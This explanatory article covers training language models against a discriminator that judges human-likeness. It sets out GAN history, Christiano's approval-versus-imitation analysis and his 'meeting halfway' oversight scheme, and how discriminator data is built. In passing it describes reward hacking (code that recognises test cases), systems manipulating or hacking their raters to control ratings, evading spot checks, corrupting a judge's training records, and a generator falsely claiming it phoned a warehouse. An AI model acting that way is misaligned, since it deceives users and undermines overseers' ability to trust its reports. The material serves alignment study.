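# Training an AI system to produce human-like outputs with another AI system as the judge

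## How one model can train another to sound human

A language model can learn to write more like people do when a second model judges its outputs. Researchers collect examples of human writing, called demonstrations, and train the second model (the discriminator) to tell them apart from the outputs of the first (the generator). For each output, the discriminator estimates the probability that a person wrote it. That estimate is the generator's reward, so training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The discriminator is then trained again on the generator's newer outputs, and the cycle repeats. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced this adversarial training in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and tested it on small images. It worked poorly on text for years. In 2025, researchers returned to it with large language models as both generator and discriminator.

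This approach is attractive because nobody has to define what makes writing human. Li, Monroe and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) that no hand-written list of the qualities of good conversation can cover everything that matters. Real conversations contain those qualities, and a discriminator can learn to recognize at least some of them.

### Probabilities, rewards and penalties

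A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018), a model trained on news text produces ungrammatical text at temperature 2.0, readable and varied sentences at 0.7, and the same sentence about a company's share price every time at 0.0.

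Training changes the model's parameters so that these probabilities shift. Supervised fine-tuning shifts them toward the demonstrations, with no judge involved. If $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the reply that a person wrote and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to that reply, supervised fine-tuning looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

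The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token. For each token in the human reply, the model reads the text before it, and training raises the probability of the token the person wrote next.

Reinforcement learning needs only a numerical reward for each thing the model does. The model samples a few replies, and training raises the probability of those whose reward beats a baseline, such as the group's average, and lowers the probability of the rest. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes reinforcement learning, where a human expert supplies rewards for good and bad behaviour, from imitation learning, where the expert demonstrates the task. Adversarial training combines the two, since people supply demonstrations and the discriminator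 turns them into rewards.

For some tasks, the reward can come from a verifier, a program that checks whether an output is correct, as unit tests do for code. No such program exists to check whether a reply to an angry customer reads as if a person wrote it.

Every reward leaves something out, and reinforcement learning often produces models that exploit the omission. For example, a coding model may write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. It can also happen when the reward comes from a discriminator. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set out to build a more robust human-or-machine classifier in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* because an ordinary one could give a nonsensical reply a high score.

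A common restraint is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $R$ for the reward, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train their generator to maximise an objective of the form

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\right).$$

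Suppose the starting model would produce a certain reply once in 1,000 tries and the trained model produces it once in ten. The natural logarithm of the ratio is $\log 100$, about 4.6, and the reply adds a tenth of that to the divergence because it appears a tenth of the time. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes the divergence. A large $\beta$ limits how far a flawed reward can pull the generator from the starting model, but it also keeps the generator close to that model in the ways it was unlike a person.

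### One round of the game

Suppose a shop wants a model that answers complaints the way its staff do. The shop has a few thousand old complaints with the staff's replies to use as demonstrations. A customer writes that a kettle came two weeks late with a cracked lid, and the generator samples four replies. One offers sincere apologies for any inconvenience and runs to three paragraphs. Another reads, "Sorry about the lid. New one's going out today."

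The discriminator reads the complaint together with each reply. It might score the long apology 0.05, the short reply 0.60, and the other two 0.15 and 0.20. The average is 0.25, so the update makes the short reply more likely and the other three less likely. The discriminator then trains on staff replies labeled "human" and the generator's new replies labeled "machine", and its parameters shift to separate them better. If the generator has started promising a replacement in every reply, the discriminator can use that promise to identify machine replies.

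Goodfellow and colleagues worked out where this leads in the ideal case. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an output $y$ the score

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{human}}(y) + p_{\text{gen}}(y)},$$

where the two terms are the probabilities that people and the generator, respectively, produce $y$. Imagine that the discriminator can see only whether a reply opens with an apology. Staff open that way a tenth of the time and the generator six tenths of the time. An apologetic opening then scores $0.1/(0.1+0.6)$, or 0.14, while any other opening scores $0.9/(0.9+0.4)$, or 0.69. The generator gains by apologising less. If it overshoots and apologises in one reply out of twenty, apologies become the better-paid option and the pull reverses. The balance point is one in ten, where every reply scores exactly one half.

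In this ideal version, the reward penalizes a habit only when the model shows it more often than people do. Damani and colleagues make the same point about features that turn up "suspiciously often" in a model's outputs. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator ends up matching the human distribution exactly if both models have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Real training meets neither condition. A score of one half is also weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because a discriminator that labels at random produces the same score, as Li and colleagues noted.

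### Copying, guessing the author, predicting a rating

Supervised fine-tuning also aims to make models resemble people, as does much other machine learning that is rarely described that way. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) observed that translation systems copy human translators and object recognition systems copy human labellers. Supervised fine-tuning differs from training with an AI judge in what it compares.

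Supervised fine-tuning compares single tokens with the choice one person made. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle at a crossroads, where the learner is given "turn right" as the answer but not the 80 per cent probability of turning right that may lie behind it. Likewise, if a staff member wrote "Sorry", that example gives "Apologies" no more credit than "Bicycle", and the model learns sensible proportions only from many examples. The discriminator, by contrast, scores a whole reply that the generator produced.

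That second feature was the original reason for bringing adversarial training to text. During supervised fine-tuning, the model always continues a human's words, but in use it continues its own. One odd word early on can put it in a situation that no demonstration covers, and errors then build up. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias, and *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) presented its method as a remedy. Caccia and colleagues later weakened this argument by finding that exposure bias did less harm than the complications of adversarial training.

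Reinforcement learning from human feedback also uses a learned judge, but that judge rewards approval, whereas a discriminator rewards human-likeness. Raters compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and the generator trains against those predictions. The two kinds of judge can be trained in almost the same way. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains its discriminator with the same kind of pairwise loss that reward models use, but the preferred reply in each pair is determined by who produced it instead of by raters.

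A reward for human-likeness and a reward for approval can easily score the same reply differently. Raters may all like a reply with a refund, a tracking number and three courteous sentences even though it is obviously machine-written, and all dislike a curt one with a typo that could pass for a tired employee's. Authorship labels take almost no work to collect, since whoever assembles the data already knows which replies came from staff, whereas ratings take people's time. However, a human-likeness reward trains the model to match the staff's writing, faults included, while an approval reward can favour replies better than any the staff wrote.

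Chi and colleagues also note that a reward model is usually a frozen judge, which developers train once and then leave fixed, while a discriminator is a co-trained judge, which keeps training alongside the generator. They consider frozen judges more prone to reward hacking. But this difference is a convention, since developers can also freeze a discriminator or update a reward model with new ratings.

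### From images to dialogue

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The method suited images because an image is a grid of numbers that can change by tiny amounts. The gradient, found using calculus, shows how to change each pixel to raise the discriminator's score, and it passes straight back into the generator's parameters.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the idea to behaviour. Its discriminator estimated whether the expert or the learner had produced a given pair of situation and action. Ho and Ermon compared this method with behavioural cloning, which is supervised fine-tuning for actions and suffers from the same build-up of errors. On a simulated humanoid, adversarial imitation matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of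 the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data on one of the nine tasks, a simple reaching exercise. The experts were themselves programs trained by reinforcement learning, so the result concerns imitation in general and is not direct evidence about human-likeness. The learner also needed roughly as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

The discriminator's gradient can't pass back through text to the generator. It might correspond to a small change in a word, but the vocabulary has no word a small step away from "refund", and picking each word at random breaks the chain of calculation back to the generator's parameters. Yu and colleagues instead treated the discriminator's score as a reward, which reinforcement learning can use without any gradient from the discriminator. Because the discriminator could score only finished texts, they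 valued a half-written sentence by having a copy of the generator complete it several times and averaging the scores of the completions.

They tested the method on classical Chinese quatrains of twenty characters. Seventy experts read 60 poems, a third of them written by people, and judged whether each was by a human or a machine. They judged 54 per cent of the adversarially trained model's poems to be human, against 42 per cent for a model trained with ordinary likelihood, the same objective as supervised fine-tuning. The test was lenient, since the experts judged only 60 per cent of the real poems to be human.

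Li and colleagues did the same for dialogue, using film subtitles as examples of human conversation. Human judges comparing single replies preferred the new system to an earlier one in 62 per cent of cases and the earlier one in 18 per cent. The replies were less dull, but a separately trained machine evaluator could still tell the best version's dialogues from human ones about 90 per cent of the time.

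### Why text stayed hard

Training was fragile. Li and colleagues describe runs that collapsed after a few hours, which they attribute to a lack of useful feedback. When the generator's replies get worse for a while, the discriminator identifies all of them as machine-written and scores them close to zero. Those scores show that the replies are bad but not what a good one would be, and the generator is very unlikely to find a good reply by random sampling, so it can't learn how to improve. Li and colleagues fixed this by also giving the generator the human reply, with a reward of 1, which amounts to mixing supervised fine-tuning back in.

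When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times for each update of the discriminator, the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading.

Outputs also lost variety. The shop's generator might find one apology that scores well and send it to everybody. An ideal discriminator would penalise the repetition immediately, but a real one takes time to learn to detect it, and by then the generator may have switched to another apology. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned of this problem in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario". It is now usually called mode collapse.

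For a while, the standard tests missed the loss of diversity in adversarially trained models. Caccia and colleagues pointed out that a model could get a perfect score on a common quality measure by printing one good sentence over and over. They measured quality and diversity together across a range of temperatures, and ordinary likelihood training beat the adversarial methods throughout. In one synthetic test of quality alone, where lower scores are better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best adversarial system in the comparison scored 6.91. An ordinary model scored 5.50 with its temperature lowered to 0.4. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap considerably, though on one of its measures the likelihood-trained model's samples still looked more diverse.

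### The return with large language models

Researchers returned to the method once both the generator and the discriminator could be large pretrained models. In 2025, Chi and colleagues used it to make smaller models resemble GPT-5-Chat, so their demonstrations came from a machine. In 2026, Damani and colleagues combined a discriminator trained on human bug fixes and stories with a reward for correctness or quality. Pretraining probably removes much of the problem Li and colleagues identified. A generator that already writes a passable reply on most attempts gives the discriminator something to reward from the first round, whereas the small networks of 2017 produced such replies almost by chance.

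Researchers are still working out the details. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which traces its method to the work of 2014 and 2016, is largely about which of the generator's outputs the discriminator should train on.

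## Choosing what to reward: resemblance, approval or a compromise

A developer who trains a generator against a judge has to decide what the judge should measure. Rewards for human-likeness and rewards for approval fail in different circumstances. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examined this choice in a series of blog posts now on the wiki Arbital. He also proposed a compromise in which the people supplying demonstrations change how they work so that the generator can copy them.

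Christiano calls the human overseer Hugh and the AI system Arthur. In *Approval directed agents*, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Act based agents*, Christiano defines an imitation learner as an agent that takes the action Hugh would tell it to take.

Neither system pursues a goal of its own in the world. A chess program that tries to win may play a move whose point Hugh can't see, whereas an approval-directed Arthur plays the move Hugh thinks is best. Christiano concludes that the weaker of the two players limits the quality of approval-directed decisions, because a move has to look good to both.

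He accepts that limit because Arthur only has to predict Hugh's rating, which can be the one Hugh would reach after hours of thought, with powerful computers and a staff of assistants. Hugh can also rate small steps, such as which lines of play the program examines, and many well-judged small steps can add up to a system smarter than Hugh. In practice, the result depends on which ratings the developer collects, because a reward model trained on ratings made in ten seconds predicts what people think after ten seconds.

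### One hundred answers

The two rewards can lead to very different outputs. Suppose, for example, that people have answered a question 100 times, and raters have marked whether they approve of each answer.

| Kind of answer | Share of human answers | Raters who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Right and plain | 70% | 70% |
| Contains a popular error | 20% | 85% |
| Right but long | 10% | 60% |

A perfect imitator gives each kind of answer as often as people do. It is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and its average approval is

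$$0.7 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.72.$$

A perfect approval maximiser gives the popular error every time. It is always wrong and earns 85 per cent.

Neither reward favours the model most developers would want, which gives the right, plain answer every time. That model gets 70 per cent approval, less than the imitator. A discriminator would also penalise it, because people make the popular error in a fifth of their answers and this model never does. By the formula for the ideal discriminator, its answers score $0.7/(0.7+1)$, or about 0.41. An answer containing the error would score 1, so the human-likeness reward would encourage the model to start making mistakes.

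A KL penalty allows compromises between resemblance and approval. If the perfect imitator is the starting model and is trained for approval, the best trade-off multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the answer's approval rate, and rescales the results to add up to one. The popular error appears in 23 per cent of answers with $\beta$ at 1, 55 per cent at 0.1 and 85 per cent at 0.05. No setting brings errors below the imitator's 20 per cent, because raters like the popular error best.

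These numbers were chosen to make approval look worse than imitation. If raters could spot the error and only 30 per cent of them approved of it, the approval maximiser would always be right and the imitator would still be wrong a fifth of the time. The result changes because approval depends on what raters can recognise, while imitation depends on what the demonstrators did.

### When approval works and when it fails

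Christiano thinks approval suits systems that are too weak to fool the user, partly because small mistakes in setting it up tend to have mild results. If an apathetic user only glances at proposals, the system becomes careless, and the user will probably notice. A system given a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has an incentive to hide the problem.

Even an attentive Hugh can mislead Arthur with a badly chosen rating scale. Suppose Arthur gives a bridge a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and expects Hugh to know whether it will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh rate the decision on what Arthur could have known and make the ratings reflect the stakes. If a safe crossing earns 1 and a fatal one 0, Arthur takes the detour only when a needless detour lowers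 its rating by less than about 0.01. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings have the same defect, because a reply that exposes a shop to a lawsuit gets the same zero as one that is merely rude.

The bigger worry is a system that searches hard for the highest rating. Christiano's *In defense of maximization* points out that the developer wants good consequences and uses approval as a stand-in for them, and that the two are most likely to differ at the extremes. Hugh may give the highest rating to a proposal he misunderstands, or to the argument that best exploits his weaknesses. In an extreme case, just viewing a proposal could compromise his computer and give the system control of the ratings.

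It isn't enough for Hugh to be smarter than Arthur. Taylor and colleagues (2016), in the research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine a system trained to write novels. It could plagiarise a book and rewrite it just enough to defeat a text search. Plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect, so even a much more intelligent reader might not notice.

Christiano proposed several defences. Hugh reviews a small fraction of Arthur's proposals before anything happens, so he judges actions without waiting for their results. Other AI systems of similar strength look for objections, or argue for a rival proposal while Hugh moderates. Christiano thought these defences were plausibly enough, though he said he would be more comfortable with a system that didn't use its ingenuity to exploit its users. I think the proposal leaves a problem open, because helpers rewarded for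 persuading Hugh have the same incentive to mislead him.

In *Act based agents*, Christiano argued that even a crude model of human wishes rules out the worst actions, since anyone can predict that users don't want to be killed. Ryan Carey replied in the comments that this seems true of actions drawn from roughly the range of things people do. But a system that optimises can still find the rare action that the model wrongly scores as excellent.

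### When imitation works and when it fails

A system that copies people well stays within the range of human behavior. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. The copycat won't devise an elaborate scheme unless its user would. It can also do more than an unaided person, because the user can work with AI tools while giving the demonstrations it learns from.

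Problems arise when the system can't copy the person exactly. Christiano's example is a robot that learns from a human how to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the human does.

The developer wants the robot to stack slowly rather than fail, but by most measures of resemblance it should fail every time. A robot that always fails matches the human in 5 per cent of cases, while one that always stacks slowly never matches, because the human never takes ten seconds. The KL divergence of the robot's behaviour from the human's is $\log 20$, about 3, for constant failure and infinite for any amount of slow stacking. An ideal discriminator would give a failure a score of $0.05/(0.05+1)$, or just under 0.05, and a slow success exactly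 zero.

Copying a person can also be harder than doing that person's job. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a system imitating an engineer working on a new jet engine might need a detailed psychological model of that engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

Christiano therefore recommends imitation for systems powerful enough to do it well. Real systems will probably have uneven abilities, and may be able to manipulate a person they can't imitate. A language model might learn to talk a customer out of a refund well before it learns to handle the complaint as an experienced employee would. Rewarding such a system for approval is risky, but rewarding it for imitation may teach it to knock over the blocks, as in the earlier example.

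### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano has the human make the task easier to copy. The scheme adds Eva, an AI discriminator that evaluates the work of Arthur, the generator, and Hugh, the human who writes the demonstrations. Arthur "tries" to fool Eva only in the sense that its training rewards doing so.

The game starts with a task, such as writing an explanatory document of a certain quality. Eva must be able to learn to tell success from failure, but the task doesn't need a formal test of success. Each round goes as follows.

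1. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task.
2. Eva reads the two outputs and guesses which came from Hugh.
3. Arthur adjusts to look more like Hugh. It has no other information about what the task is.
4. Hugh adjusts to look more like Arthur, but he must always complete the task.
5. Eva learns from the new outputs, and the round repeats.

Play continues until Eva can no longer tell the players apart, or Hugh can't look like Arthur and still succeed, or Arthur can't look like Hugh.

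In the block-stacking example, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds and stop knocking the blocks over. The judge would then recognize Arthur by a failure to stack them, but would mistake Arthur's slow stacking for Hugh's.

The scheme can help with the 100 answers only if Hugh recognises the popular error. If he does, he must leave it out, and he can also drop the long answers if Arthur can't write them. Both players can then settle on correct, plain answers. If Hugh believes the error himself, he will keep making it, and Arthur will learn it from him.

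Under this scheme, staff at the shop from the previous section would have to write more like the generator, which might tend to write three-paragraph apologies. The two could converge on a style that no employee would naturally use. This compromise suits a developer who wants a task done by means that people accept, but it is a poor fit for one who wants replies that sound like ordinary staff.

### What Hugh and Arthur can both do

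Christiano describes the scheme as reaching the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur, which is roughly what both of them can do. More exactly, the intersection can accomplish a task, relative to Eva, if Hugh and Arthur can each accomplish it in such a way that Eva can't tell them apart. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, both can move but their intersection can't, because Eva can tell walking from crawling.

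Suppose the game has ended and Arthur still can't do the task. Hugh always succeeds, and Eva can tell success from failure, so Eva can tell Hugh from Arthur. Eva's rule for telling them apart also divides the successful methods into a set $H$, which Eva would attribute to Hugh, and a set $A$, which Eva would attribute to Arthur. Arthur can't use any method in $H$, or it would have passed as Hugh, and Hugh can't use any method in $A$, or Eva would have mistaken him for Arthur.

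Christiano defines the intersection as able to achieve the task if Eva cannot learn any division into $H$ and $A$ for which both of those statements hold.

Here is an invented case, in which the task is to show a customer how to fit a new kettle lid.

| Method | Can Hugh use it? | Can Arthur use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Talk the customer through it by phone | Yes | No |
| Film himself fitting a lid | Yes | No |
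| Write five numbered steps | Yes | Yes |
| Write steps for all 300 kettles in a minute | No | Yes |

Eva has to put the five numbered steps in either $H$ or $A$. If she puts them in $H$, Arthur can write them and pass as Hugh, and if she puts them in $A$, Hugh can write them and pass as Arthur. Either way, one player can pass as the other, so the scheme can teach Arthur this task. Without that row, Eva could put the phone call and the film in $H$ and the 300 sets of steps in $A$, and neither player could pass as the other.

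The rows have to separate every difference Eva can detect. If Hugh's numbered steps always mention how the lid feels when it clicks into place, and Arthur's never do, Eva can split the row for numbered steps in two. Hugh can merge the two halves by leaving that detail out, as long as the customer can still fit the lid.

A less perceptive Eva can draw fewer distinctions, which makes the intersection larger but the resemblance looser. The argument still fails if Eva cannot recognise success. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a discriminator that understands grammar but not content, which would train a generator to produce grammatical answers whether or not they were correct. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, similarly warns that an imitator could do very inhuman things too subtle for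 a weaker discriminator to notice.

The argument also assumes that both players find the methods available to them. Arthur may be able to write five good steps but never happen to try, a problem Li and colleagues encountered with dialogue. Christiano's definition accounts for this because it is based on what each player can *learn* to do, so the answer depends on the training method as well as the task.

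### Apprenticeship learning

Much of the scheme resembles the method in Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), as Christiano explains in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng describe each situation by a list of features, such as the points and stars collected in a video game, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features.

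Write $\mu_E$ for the expert's average feature totals and $\mu_j$ for those of the $j$-th strategy the learner has tried. A classifier, in Eva's role, looks for the weights $w$ that best separate the expert from every strategy so far:

$$\max_{\|w\| \le 1}\; \min_j\; w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu_j).$$

Reinforcement learning, in Arthur's role, then finds the strategy that scores highest under those weights. That strategy is added to the list, and the process repeats until the gap is small. If some mixture of the learner's strategies has feature totals within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's under any weights of length at most 1, so nobody has to know the true weights.

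Christiano notes that if Eva trained only against Arthur's latest strategy, instead of comparing the expert with every earlier strategy too, the two could cycle forever, with Eva losing each time.

Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner can optimise any such reward as well as the human can. Christiano considers the case where it can't. Suppose the human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner is unable to do. Eva may adopt the rule that whoever collects a star is human. The learner then keeps trying to collect stars and may end up with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Under Christiano's proposal, the human learns the rule, stops collecting stars and keeps scoring points. Eva then has to find another difference, which gives the learner a more useful reward.

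Christiano also observes that Abbeel and Ng's learner can never outperform the expert and that it reproduces every quirk the features can measure. Meeting halfway removes only the quirks that Hugh can give up.

### Does Hugh have to understand Eva?

Hugh can't avoid looking human to Eva unless he has some idea of what gives him away. Christiano says that Hugh must be able to understand Eva's model well enough to know how it constrains him. If Eva used Abbeel and Ng's weighted sum, he might be able to just read the weights. A large language model used as the discriminator has billions of parameters and no list of feature weights for him to read.

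Christiano counts trial and error as one way to meet the requirement, which makes it weaker than it first appears. Hugh could write 20 correct replies, have Eva score them and submit the one it rates most like Arthur's. He would need detailed scores and patience, but he wouldn't need to understand how Eva works. Christiano also suggests training Eva to explain its judgments, and using an optimisation method to find a small change to Hugh's behaviour that fools Eva.

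Both of those shortcuts can go wrong. If an explanation is inaccurate, Hugh would give up something that Eva never used. A search may find a flaw in Eva instead of common ground with Arthur. For example, if Eva attributes every reply with a semicolon to Arthur, Hugh can fool Eva by adding semicolons, without making his replies any easier to copy. Retraining Eva on his new replies should eventually remove that flaw, but it takes more of Hugh's time.

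### Checking only now and then

Playing every round with a human would take far too much work. Christiano's version for everyday use involves Hugh only occasionally.

Arthur receives the information it needs about a situation and proposes an action, $x$. Usually the system carries out $x$. Sometimes, at random or when another AI system suspects a mistake, the system pauses before carrying out $x$. Hugh studies the situation and Eva gets the same background, both without seeing $x$. Hugh may question Eva to learn how it is likely to judge. He then produces his own action, $x'$, which must be what he would want Arthur to do and should also look like Arthur's work. Finally, Eva sees both actions and guesses which one is Hugh's.

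| Eva's guess | Eva's payoff | Arthur's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | +1 |

If Eva guesses right with probability $p$, Arthur's expected payoff is $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$. This is −0.8 when $p = 0.9$ and zero when Eva can do no better than a coin toss ($p = 0.5$).

Arthur chooses $x$ to maximise this payoff on the assumption that the check takes place. This removes an incentive to avoid checks. When Eva is better than chance, Arthur loses on average from being checked, so a system that instead gave unchecked actions a payoff of zero could gain by looking unsuspicious to whatever triggers the checks.

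Hiding $x$ from Hugh also protects him from manipulation. An approval-directed Arthur can show its rater a persuasive argument, but here Hugh commits to $x'$ before he could read one. Only Eva reads $x$ during the check, so any trick in it has to fool Eva.

### Whether the scheme aims at outside results

Christiano claims that no process in the scheme optimises, explicitly or implicitly, for any external consequence. All the optimisation toward the task happens in Hugh's decisions, and Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

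This describes the payoffs correctly. Arthur earns the same +1 whether or not the customer's lid fits, and the guess is over before the system carries out the action, so Arthur can't raise that round's payoff by changing anything in the world.

Consequences still affect Arthur's training through Eva's judgments. Christiano expects Eva to treat a catastrophic action as a sign that Arthur chose it, since Hugh would hardly ever do such a thing, and this gives Arthur a reason to avoid catastrophe. But the training responds only to consequences that Eva predicts.

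The claim also depends on keeping the rounds separate. If a developer trained Arthur on the total payoff from many rounds, Arthur could gain by making Eva easier to fool in later rounds, for example by corrupting the records Eva learns from. Christiano's rule that Arthur considers only the current round excludes this, so the training code has to implement that rule.

Christiano expects that Hugh may need extensive help from AI assistants to find an action that suits him and resembles Arthur's. If those assistants pursue outcomes, they are doing some of the optimisation instead of Hugh.

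Finally, a payoff describes what training selects for, but the resulting network may work differently inside. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano warns that a system that maximised reported approval in tests need not do so in general. Similarly, an Arthur that has passed as Hugh in every check so far may not always do so. A later section discusses whether passing as human would make a system safe.

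### From the 2015 post to current training

Taylor and colleagues date *Mimicry and meeting halfway* to 19 September 2015, when adversarial training was about a year old. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, funded the work with a grant.

The post contains no experiment. Christiano presented the scheme as a simple first proposal and expected more sophisticated ones to follow. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of no research into which human tasks a machine could imitate with some sort of guarantee. In 2017, MIRI still described analyzing such schemes as open research.

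Researchers have since trained many pairs like Arthur and Eva, but nobody played Hugh's part in the text systems described so far. For example, the scriptwriters behind Li and colleagues' film subtitles could not revise their lines after seeing what the discriminator had learned. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full game, in which a person rewrites the demonstrations to look more like the generator's work.

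Christiano thinks researchers already meet their systems halfway without calling it that, because they choose tasks the systems can accomplish using methods the systems can imitate. The shop could do the same by removing old replies that employees wrote after phoning the warehouse before training starts. If those replies stay in, the discriminator may learn to treat a report from the warehouse as a sign that a person wrote the reply. The reward would then encourage the generator to write "I've just checked with the warehouse", even though it has no phone.

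## Building the discriminator

Before training a discriminator, the shop has to choose which staff replies to keep, which machine replies to compare them with, and how much of each exchange to include. The discriminator learns to tell the two groups apart by whatever difference is easiest to detect. The reward then trains the generator to remove that difference, whether or not it affects how human the replies sound.

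Gul, Laban and colleagues describe these choices in detail in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026). They trained a user simulator, a model that plays the human side of a chat so that developers can test an assistant without recruiting people. Their generator has 8 billion parameters and their discriminator has 395 million.

### Collecting and pairing the examples

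Gul and colleagues started with 3.2 million real chats between people and AI assistants and kept 199,249. They dropped chats that had only one user message, weren't in English, or opened with words that recurred dozens of times. They also filtered by the names of four video game characters to exclude one prolific user. Templates like these could mislead a discriminator if left in, as the shop's warehouse replies could.

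A language model then summarised what the user wanted in each chat. The simulator used the summary to hold its own conversation with an assistant, so each real conversation had a simulated one about the same task. Without this matching, a discriminator can use the topic to tell real conversations from simulated ones. If the shop's staff replies were mostly about kettles and its machine replies mostly about toasters, a reply would earn a reward for containing the word "kettle".

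Pairing each human reply with one machine reply also keeps the data balanced. With nine human replies for every machine reply, a discriminator that always answered "human" would be right 90 per cent of the time. Even an ideal discriminator would give a reply that staff and generator were equally likely to write a score of $0.9/(0.9+0.1) = 0.9$, rather than the 0.5 it would give with balanced data.

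### Deciding how much to show

The discriminator in this system reads only the user's messages. When Gul and colleagues included the assistant's messages too, the discriminator could separate real from simulated conversations perfectly, because the assistants in the two sets had different styles. That made it useless for training the simulator, which has no control over how the assistant writes and so could not have improved its reward.

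Gul and colleagues showed the discriminator the summary of the task. Real conversations always match their summaries, so a simulated user who wanders off the subject looks less real. This seems to have had a large effect on how well the simulator covered the task. When they removed the separate reward for coverage in one experiment, the simulator still covered 89.8 per cent of the required points. Developers can also show the discriminator a summary or a fragment of each output, using a rule called a feature map, which a later section covers.

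### Test sets and hard cases

A discriminator can memorise its training examples, so developers test it on examples it hasn't seen. Gul and colleagues split their data by user instead of by conversation, which keeps one person's habits from appearing in both parts. They also set aside 3,200 conversations to train the first discriminator and 1,000 to validate it, none of which were used to train the simulator.

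This kind of test covers only the generator's current outputs, which will change during training. Developers therefore add hard cases, such as outputs that fooled an earlier judge. Gul and colleagues similarly retrain the discriminator every 25 training steps, taking half the data from the latest 25 steps and half from all earlier ones. The older half makes it harder for the simulator to return to a trick that the discriminator has already learned to catch.

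### Echo-N1's three kinds of data

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) at the start-up NatureSelect trained a companion chatbot of the same name, partly on a human-likeness reward. They collected human conversations from pairs of annotators who chatted over four or five days, and generated machine conversations by having models talk to each other. Editors then removed typos and verbal tics from the human conversations and rewrote robotic phrases in the machine ones. The discriminator's examples came from this corpus, so the editing may have removed some of the differences the discriminator was supposed to learn.

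Some of the examples are single utterances without surrounding conversation, each labeled as produced by a person or a model. The discriminator can learn only about wording and style from these utterances.

Other training examples include the conversation before the reply. Zhang and colleagues took human dialogues and replaced the last reply in some of them with one written by a model, so the discriminator could also learn to judge whether a reply fits the conversation.

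To make the shuffled examples, Zhang and colleagues swapped the final user messages of two dialogues and kept the replies in place. In the shop's case, a customer who asks about opening hours would be told, "Sorry about the lid. New one's going out today." The reply sounds human but doesn't answer the question. They don't state how they labelled these exchanges, but they wanted the discriminator to rely on coherence, which suggests that a mismatch counted against the "human" label. If so, the label no longer records who wrote the reply, and the reward is for replies that both sound human and make sense.

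### A yes-or-no reward

Zhang and colleagues trained two discriminators, one that reads the reply alone and one that also reads the conversation. If $x$ is whatever the discriminator reads, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(\text{human} \mid x) > p(\text{machine} \mid x),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the earlier example, the shop's four replies scored 0.05, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.20. Under this rule they would earn 0, 1, 0 and 0. A reply that scores 0.51 earns as much as one that scores 0.99, so the generator gains nothing from making a reply look more human once it scores above 0.5.

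Both discriminators are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *RRC* (2026), a paper on building rewards from rankings, calls this type a generative reward model. The main alternative is a numerical reward model, which converts a language model's internal representation of the text directly into a score.

### Why a prompted model wasn't enough

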